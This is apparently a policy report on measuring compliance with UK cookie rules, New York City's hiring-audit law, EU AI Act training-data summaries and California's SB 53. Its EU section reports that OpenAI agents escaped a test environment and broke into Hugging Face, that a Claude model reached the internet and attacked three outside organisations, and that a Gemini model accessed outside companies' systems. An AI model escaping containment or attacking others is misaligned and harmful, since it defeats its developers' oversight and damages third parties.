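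The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began its review with the 100 most visited websites. It requested changes from 53 of them in 2023 and extended the review to the top 200 the following year, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The ICO also investigated individual companies, but slowly. Its investigation of Sky Betting and Gaming took nearly two years, according to Slaughter and May's *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech*.

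On 23 January 2025 the ICO (2025) announced that it would bring the top 1,000 websites into compliance. It had already assessed the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them (67%), a total that probably includes the earlier 53. According to its *Online tracking strategy update* (2025), the ICO had written to all 1,000 by July and was assessing their replies. It had set itself an end-of-year deadline.

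The ICO failed a website that stored non-essential advertising cookies before the visitor could choose, made rejecting them harder than accepting them, or placed them without consent. These tests cover both the banner and what the website does, but only for advertising cookies.

In December 2025 the ICO (2025) reported that 415 websites (41.5%) had passed without intervention. Of the 585 that failed at first, 564 (96%) fixed the problems the ICO tested for after it contacted them, bringing the total that passed to 979 (97.9%). Letters were enough for most. The ICO opened investigations where letters did not work, and sent 17 preliminary enforcement notices, which warn of formal action. By April 2026, the number of passing websites had reached 992 (99.2%), according to the ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2026).

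The ICO's starting rate is plausible. In the summer of 2024, Nouwens and colleagues found a reject option on 42% of banners on popular British websites, although their sample and test differed from the ICO's. The ICO recorded a rise of 56 percentage points in about a year, which is much too fast to be the general European trend. Compliance in the sample that Dimova and colleagues followed rose by 28 points in six years.

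The letters may not have caused all of that rise. The ICO also worked with trade bodies and with the companies that supply banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 websites. Two suppliers, OneTrust and Usercentrics, developed templates for Britain that follow the ICO's guidance. Meanwhile, the Data (Use and Access) Act was increasing the maximum fine for breaking cookie rules, according to Mondaq's *ICO cookie crackdown 2.0*. The ICO did not leave a group of similar websites alone for comparison, so nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

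It's also unclear how many websites relapsed. The ICO said it would keep testing so that websites did not quietly return to unlawful practices, but its April update doesn't give the number that passed once and later failed. Its figure of 992 counts websites that passed "at the time of their most recent test", so a website that passed in November and started tracking again in January would still count as compliant in April if the ICO had not retested it.

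Outsiders can't repeat the test on the same websites because the regulator has not released the list. The ICO's *IC-479478-B9S0* (2026), a notice dated 4 March, records that the regulator withheld the data on the top 1,000 websites when someone requested it.

An outside audit of other British websites found much lower compliance. ALT Agency, a web agency in Birmingham, tested 200 household-name websites in 2026, and 120 of them (60%) set tracking cookies before the visitor had consented, according to Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*. If all 200 had been on the ICO's list, at most eight could have failed, based on the ICO's April figures.

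One likely reason for the gap is that ALT Agency counted analytics cookies, which measure how people use a website, while the ICO looked only at advertising cookies. The new British law also lets websites use some cookies for statistics without consent, provided they explain this and offer a simple way to object, so some of the cookies ALT Agency counted may be lawful. Many of the 200 websites may not be on the ICO's list, and others may have stopped complying after the ICO checked them. A web agency may benefit from finding faults in websites, and a regulator benefits from reporting that its campaign worked. Until someone publishes results for a known list of websites, the ICO's 99% is best read as the share of websites that had passed its three checks at least once.

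### Withdrawing consent

Studies have also measured compliance with the GDPR's rule on withdrawing consent, and the rates are no better than those for cookie banners. When a visitor withdraws consent, the companies that received their data need to be told. Tang and colleagues cite Kancherla and colleagues (2024), who found that 74% of websites did not inform third parties that a visitor had rejected cookies. They also cite Sanchez-Rola and colleagues (2019), who checked 2,000 websites by hand and found that only 2.5% erased cookies after placing them. Website owners can meet the visible part of the rule with a button, but the rest depends on companies exchanging messages that the visitor never sees.

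Both rates concern online tracking, where compliance reduces advertising revenue. They don't measure whether companies comply better with GDPR duties that don't threaten their revenue, such as giving people a copy of their personal data on request. Compliance with that duty is harder to measure because the company replies only to the person who asked. A researcher would have to send requests one at a time and judge whether each reply was complete, without knowing what data the company held. Li and colleagues found that most evidence on the GDPR is either self-reported or already public, which suggests that few researchers have done this. Companies may therefore comply less with cookie rules than with other GDPR duties, or their violations of the other duties may just be harder to detect.

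## Hiring-algorithm audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. A few months after enforcement began, researchers searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them (4.6%). The true compliance rate could be close to 5% or close to 100%, depending on how many of those employers used software that the law covers. Outsiders can't check this the way they can check website tracking with a browser, because only an employer knows how much its hiring software influences its decisions.

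### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion with a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. The council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

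The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. In an example from the Rules of the City of New York, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination.

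Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that employers don't have to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. An employer could therefore comply with Local Law 144 by publishing an audit showing that its software selects women half as often as men.

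The law allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. A penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York starts at $375. Each day that an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so the total could be higher.

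### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and experience 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30%, and interviews and experience 35% each, so the law does not apply. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many employers may never have written them down. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that it is exempt. A numerical threshold, such as the computing power used to define a frontier AI developer, leaves less room for this kind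 of judgement.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues examined the 46 public comments from the final round of rule-making. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to claim the law didn't apply to them. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

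The duties also fall only on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease the software from vendors. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The guidance exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion.

### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5.2%) had posted an audit and 12 (4.5%) had posted a notice.

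The way the sample was chosen may have raised these rates. Most of the employers on the researchers' list had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, but the list also drew on an earlier search that had found 14 employers with posted audits. If all 14 were on the final list of 511, a random sample of 391 would include about 11 of them, which could account for more than half of the 18 audits. Some of the 14 might have been on the list anyway because they had hired Cornell graduates. On the other hand, the students may have missed some audits, because employers posted them in different places, such as page footers and FAQs.

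The larger problem is null compliance, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit. The table shows the compliance rate for different shares of employers using a covered tool, assuming all 18 employers with audits needed them.

| Share of employers using a covered tool | Number of employers | Share of those with a posted audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 4.6% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |
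| 25% | about 98 | 18% |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% |
| 4.6% | 18 | 100% |

Employers' answers suggest that the lower rows are closer to the truth. The researchers emailed employers about their findings, and 26 replied. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them and three said it did in some way. If those replies were typical, the law would apply to about 45 of the 391 employers, and 18 audits would give a compliance rate of about 40%. But employers that reply may differ from those that don't, and each judged its own case, so some of the 23 may have been wrong to say they were exempt.

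Some of the 18 may also have published an audit without being required to. One employer posted its audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not a covered tool. If that employer was right, it should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the compliance rate.

Of the 18 employers that published an audit, only 11 had visibly posted a notice as well. The other seven may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the law allows, but the students did not apply for jobs and so could not check.

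### Missing and unfavourable audits

The published audits look surprisingly good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios (2%) below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Any of those clients that kept using the tool were breaking the law, but the auditors' accounts don't show how many did.

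One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and then removed it before the students' search. The employer did not reply to the researchers. It may have removed the audit to hide the result or because it had stopped using the software in New York.

The legal risk of publishing a poor result gives an employer a financial reason to withhold it. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, after its software rejected older applicants. If publishing a poor audit raised the risk of a similar settlement by ten percentage points, it would add $36,500 to the expected cost of complying. An employer facing the maximum yearly fine of $547,500 would then save money by complying only if it thought the chance of that fine was at least 7%, even if the audit were free.

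The published figures also leave out some groups, because auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### What auditors could obtain

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. They recruited many of the participants through personal networks and recommendations, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part. The interviews show the kinds of problems auditors met in the first months of the law, but not how common those problems were.

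Auditors had major difficulty getting the data they needed. The employer must by law obtain an audit, but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors blocked their access. Auditors often worked through a database or software connection that gave them only a limited selection of data. Some clients handed over little at first and gave full access only after early results suggested a problem.

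Some employers had no data on applicants' race or sex, and some of them argued that their software could not be biased because they had never collected any. The city forbids auditors to guess race or sex, but interviewees said that auditors often still inferred them from applicants' names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the US population is. Employers without enough data can lawfully use other employers' records or test data instead.

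The choice of data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, an impact ratio of 0.6. For sales jobs, it selects 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women, a ratio of 1. An audit of both sets of jobs combined would report a ratio of 0.92, and an audit of sales jobs alone would report no difference. The city's guidance doesn't specify which historical data to use, although the summary must explain where the data came from. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

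*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave it to auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence. The city does not approve auditors. Interviewees disagreed about whether an independent auditor could also advise the client, and said some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. Under the city's guidance, people who work for the employer are not independent, so those audits would count as formal but not substantive compliance.

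### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

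Neither figure is a compliance rate for New York employers. DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published an audit, while the students found none for most of the employers they searched. If each of the 17 potential violations were at a different company, 17 of the 32 companies (53%) would have a potential violation, but a few companies could account for all 17.

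Even so, the gap between one and 17 suggests that DCWP's review was poor at detecting bad audits. In that review, the agency did not use its formal workbook for investigations or seek the help available from the city's technology office. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led the agency, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described the agency's approach as "education-first".

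DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about hiring tools during the period under review, according to Hoodline (2026). The complaint system was part of the problem, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

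Applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain. Under DCWP's guidance, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this system it would probably have received few complaints even if most employers were breaking the law.

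*Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did. The Comptroller's staff looked for possible violators in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, two sources that DCWP did not routinely check.

### Changes since the audit

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and staff training. It agreed to monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations, so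 it may never establish how many were actual violations.

Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, now advises employers to list the automated hiring tools they use. The students' search and the Comptroller's audit predate Levine's appointment, so neither shows whether more employers now comply.

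## Training-data summaries under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training data. By early December 2026, researchers in Dublin had found 80 of these summaries and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one, which gives a compliance rate of 63%. The number that must comply is easier to estimate than it was for New York's hiring law, because AI models are public products with names. But most of the summaries from the largest developers give little useful detail about where the data came from.

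### What companies have to publish

The European Commission says companies must use an official template with three parts. The first identifies the company and the model and gives the types and approximate amount of training data. The second lists the data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, which is often generated by other AI models. The third covers how the company handled copyright and removed illegal content.

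The template requires the most detail about scraped websites. A company must name its crawlers (the programs that copy web pages), give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that when the template came out, it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all content together.

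The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, nine days after the Commission published the template. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the EU market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

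A company must publish the summary by the time it launches the model in the EU, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. Developers of open-source models have the same duty. One summary can cover several models if it names each one and the content would be identical for all of them.

These rules leave companies some discretion over which of their models must comply immediately. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that a company might describe a new release as an update to an older model and claim the 2027 deadline. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that in January 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately.

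### The Dublin count

No official register of summaries exists, so finding out who has published one takes research, as Maynard found when collecting them. The fullest count is *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. The 63% rate is the website's 80 summaries divided by the 126 models on its lists.

Some of those summaries were not yet due. The lab's lists don't include release dates, but at least 14 of the 80 summaries are for models that came out before August 2025. Microsoft published 12 of these, including one for Phi-1, from 2023. The other two are for Pleias 1.0 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Writer's Palmyra X5, which is on the list of missing summaries, also came out before August 2025. Without these 15 models, the rate is 66 out of 111, or 59%. This figure is approximate because the deadline depends on when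 a model reached the EU market, and some names on the lists, such as Mistral's Devstral Small, cover versions from before and after August 2025.

The rate varies much more between companies:

| Company | Summaries found | Judged missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| ByteDance | 4 | 0 | 100% |
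| Meta | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Google | 2 | 14 | 13% |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 22 others | 27 | 11 | 71% |
| All 32 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

Microsoft accounts for a quarter of the summaries, and without it the rate falls to 57%. Of the 32 companies, 28 (88%) have published at least one summary, but only 19 (59%) have no model on the missing list.

Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for Claude models numbered 4.1 to 4.6. The lab found a summary for every later version on its lists. Anthropic seems to have started publishing summaries with new releases without adding them for the earlier models, which the lab thinks also needed them.

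### Why the missing list is preliminary

The lab calls the list preliminary and asks readers to send in any summaries it has missed. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the researchers said they had found only by chance the pages with Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Some of the 46 may therefore exist in places where nobody has looked. That would raise the publication rate, but a summary that trained researchers can't find may still break the rule that it must be clearly visible.

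It is also hard to tell which models a summary covers. Google has published single documents for broad groups such as the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", while Anthropic has published separate ones for models in the same family. If Google's summaries properly covered all 14 of its models counted as lacking one, the overall rate would rise from 63% to 75%. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if it is based on Luna, but said in August that it intended to treat such models separately in future.

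Several robotics and speech models on the list may not be general-purpose, so their developers could argue that the duty does not apply.

Both lists leave out other models. In August the lab could not find summaries for models released by several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi, but none of these five was on either list in December. If each had one model that needed a summary, the rate by model would fall to 61% and the share of companies with at least one summary to 76%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few days after the duty began, is also missing from both lists.

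### How the researchers score a summary

The lab grades summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The paper divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the company gives contact details and whether its links work. An evaluator gives each check 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient or missing. A second person then verifies the result.

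AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* weights each check from 1 to 25, depending on how much a reader would lose without the information. If a section had only two checks, with weights of 25 and 1, a summary that passed only the first would score 96%. The score leaves out checks that do not apply, so a company that used no synthetic data loses no points by leaving those fields blank.

Each summary gets two grades. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can find, understand and act on the information, for example to enforce their copyright. An A requires at least 90%, a B+ 80%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%.

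The grades are not legal findings. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and had not tested the method with copyright holders or the AI Office. They also treat optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that provide extra information, so a summary can lose marks for omitting something the law doesn't require. The evaluators can't inspect the training data and generally have to assume the information is accurate, so a company could get a good grade for a detailed summary that left out a whole dataset.

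### Publishing without informing

Small open developers have the best grades. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI each have at least one summary with an A+ for usefulness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have 21 graded summaries between them. Four of these have a C for usefulness and 17 have a D+, and all 21 have a C or C+ for transparency.

The compliance rate is much lower when the test includes the quality of the summaries. The table leaves out the 16 summaries that the lab had found but not yet graded.

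| Test | Models that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A summary exists | 64 of 110 | 58% |
| At least 60% for both transparency and usefulness | 19 of 110 | 17% |
| At least 80% for both | 10 of 110 | 9% |

The 60% threshold is probably closer to the legal standard. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz judged in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that four of the first five summaries clearly met the Act's requirements, and one of them had scored only 71% for usefulness.

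In AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI scored 24% for usefulness on scraped data, and Google's two summaries scored zero for usefulness on public datasets. In August the lab reported that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most companies that used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, didn't say which version they used, so publishers couldn't check whether the archive contained their pages. Other answers were too vague to be useful. Microsoft, for example, said it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

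Part of the gap may reflect how different companies get their data. Ten summaries scored at least 80% on both measures, and the lab marked usefulness on scraped data as not applicable for eight of them. Bria, for example, said it trained its 3.2 model only on licensed data, which takes relatively little explaining. But the other two scored 100% for usefulness on scraped data, so a developer that scrapes websites can still write a useful summary.

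Large developers also have more to lose from a full summary. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which websites the company had scraped. None of the summaries the lab had read by August mentioned a data source that was the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. As with New York's hiring audits, a company that discloses more may give evidence to people who want to sue it. A vague summary avoids that risk and still counts as formal compliance.

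### From five summaries to 80

The first review, in January 2026, found five summaries. Four were from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria, and the fifth was a Microsoft file that resembled the template but lacked the official title. More than five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

| Date | Found | Judged missing | Share found |
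|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The start of enforcement plausibly explains the rise from five to 39. In January the researchers found no summary from any of the six large developers they checked first, but several of the six had published one by 7 August, five days after the AI Office's powers began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had suggested that companies were buying time until August 2026 and waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary. In the deterrence model, the chance of a penalty was zero before enforcement began, whatever the maximum fine.

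But the companies may also have needed time to prepare. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. The AI Office also discussed compliance with developers throughout that first year, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The lab's counts don't show when each company published, so we can't tell whether companies rushed to publish in late July. There is also no comparison group of similar developers that faced the same duty without the prospect of a fine.

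The increase since August is even harder to attribute to enforcement. The number of summaries doubled, but the number of missing ones more than doubled, so the share published fell slightly. Developers had released more models, and the lab had planned to count related models separately. At least ten of the 41 summaries added since August are for old Microsoft models that don't need one until August 2027. Some of the others may have been online before August, but the lab hadn't found them.

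The increase in summaries from Chinese companies fits the enforcement explanation better. In August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. In between, the AI Office started sending formal questions to companies in Asia as well as Europe and the United States.

### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received one. The requests covered compliance with European copyright rules, including the training-data summary, according to Nemko Digital.

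In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August. In its requests, the Office now assumes that a company has already worked out which rules apply to it and written the necessary documents. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models, had to answer additional questions.

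The Commission did not name the recipients. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reported that the Commission confirmed separate contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say whether they were among the 30. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many companies replied or how many replies were adequate, though the AI Office can. The Office sent the same type of request to a fixed group of companies. If it follows up with warnings and deadlines, this could become a sweep like the British regulator's review of cookie banners. The Commission said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the AI Office would check whether summaries conform to the template, which would test substantive compliance as well as publication.

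### The Code of Practice

The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter includes safety frameworks like those California requires under SB 53.

Blankvoort and colleagues describe Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as signatories, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so listing it is a mistake unless it signed later.

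Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets several of the Act's duties. On copyright, for example, signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Companies that do not sign must find another way to show that they comply. The AI Office supervises both groups, and both must publish training-data summaries using a separate, mandatory template.

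Signing the code of practice has been a poor guide to which companies publish summaries. In January 2026, the researchers could not find a summary from Anthropic, Google, Mistral or OpenAI, all of which had signed. By December, Google had 14 models on the list of those missing summaries. xAI, which rejected the code's transparency chapter, had none on that list, although it had far fewer models on the lab's lists overall.

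### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's best-known inquiries under the Act concern security incidents, not training data. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

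Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the recipients.

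On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So both companies have replied, but nobody outside the Commission knows whether their replies satisfied it.

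The main legal question is whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and both occurred during tests. Some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the AI Office's authority, but Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer also matters to other developers, such as Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption applies, none of these escapes breached the Act's rules on managing risk.

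Opening an investigation would not establish a violation. Under procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, a company can see the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The outcome would also not show whether Anthropic's six missing summaries or OpenAI's four break the law.

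## Safety frameworks and incident reports under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to many of the same companies as the EU AI Act, but it deals with catastrophic risk instead of training data. Since 1 January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the most serious incidents to the state. The six best-known American developers have all published a framework, so formal compliance with the publication duty looks high. Outsiders know much less about whether developers follow their frameworks and report incidents as required. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

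### What the law requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

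The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

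| Duty | Who must do it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | The public |
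| Send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | The state, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers | The state, in confidence |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law does not require any particular approach. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". But SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with whatever framework it publishes, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate.

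The confidential documents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a portal described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not prevent them from reporting a violation or a serious danger to the public, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees who notice a violation would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

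A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that skipped a transparency report would break the law without risking this fine. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

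In the deterrence model, even the full $1 million fine is a weak incentive for a company this size. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard that would delay an AI model's release by a month and cost the developer $20 million in sales. Even if the Attorney General were certain to detect the violation and win the maximum penalty, the developer would save $19 million by skipping the safeguard. The fine is a stronger incentive to write and publish a document, which may cost well under $1 million. The deterrence model therefore predicts high formal compliance with SB 53 but gives much less reason to expect developers to keep costly promises.

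### Who is covered and what they have published

SB 53 doesn't name the companies it covers. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue but usually can't check how much computing power went into a model. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of covered companies, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law's effect.

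The most obvious candidates for large frontier developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) includes safety frameworks from all six. If these are the only large frontier developers, all six have formally complied with the duty to publish a framework. The list is a guess based on the companies' size and prominence.

Zhu's full collection covers twelve developers, but it can't give a better estimate of the compliance rate, because Zhu chose companies that had already published a framework, which excludes any large developer that never did. The collection also includes companies that SB 53 may not bind, such as Naver of South Korea.

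The six companies' frameworks are also weak evidence that SB 53 changed what they do. Major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in the law.

Measuring compliance with the duty to publish transparency reports would take more work. A developer can comply by including the required information in a system card, the technical document that many companies release with a new model. Someone would have to list every new or substantially modified model released since January and check each card for the release date, supported languages, intended uses and, for large developers, the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Zhu left system cards out of the study.

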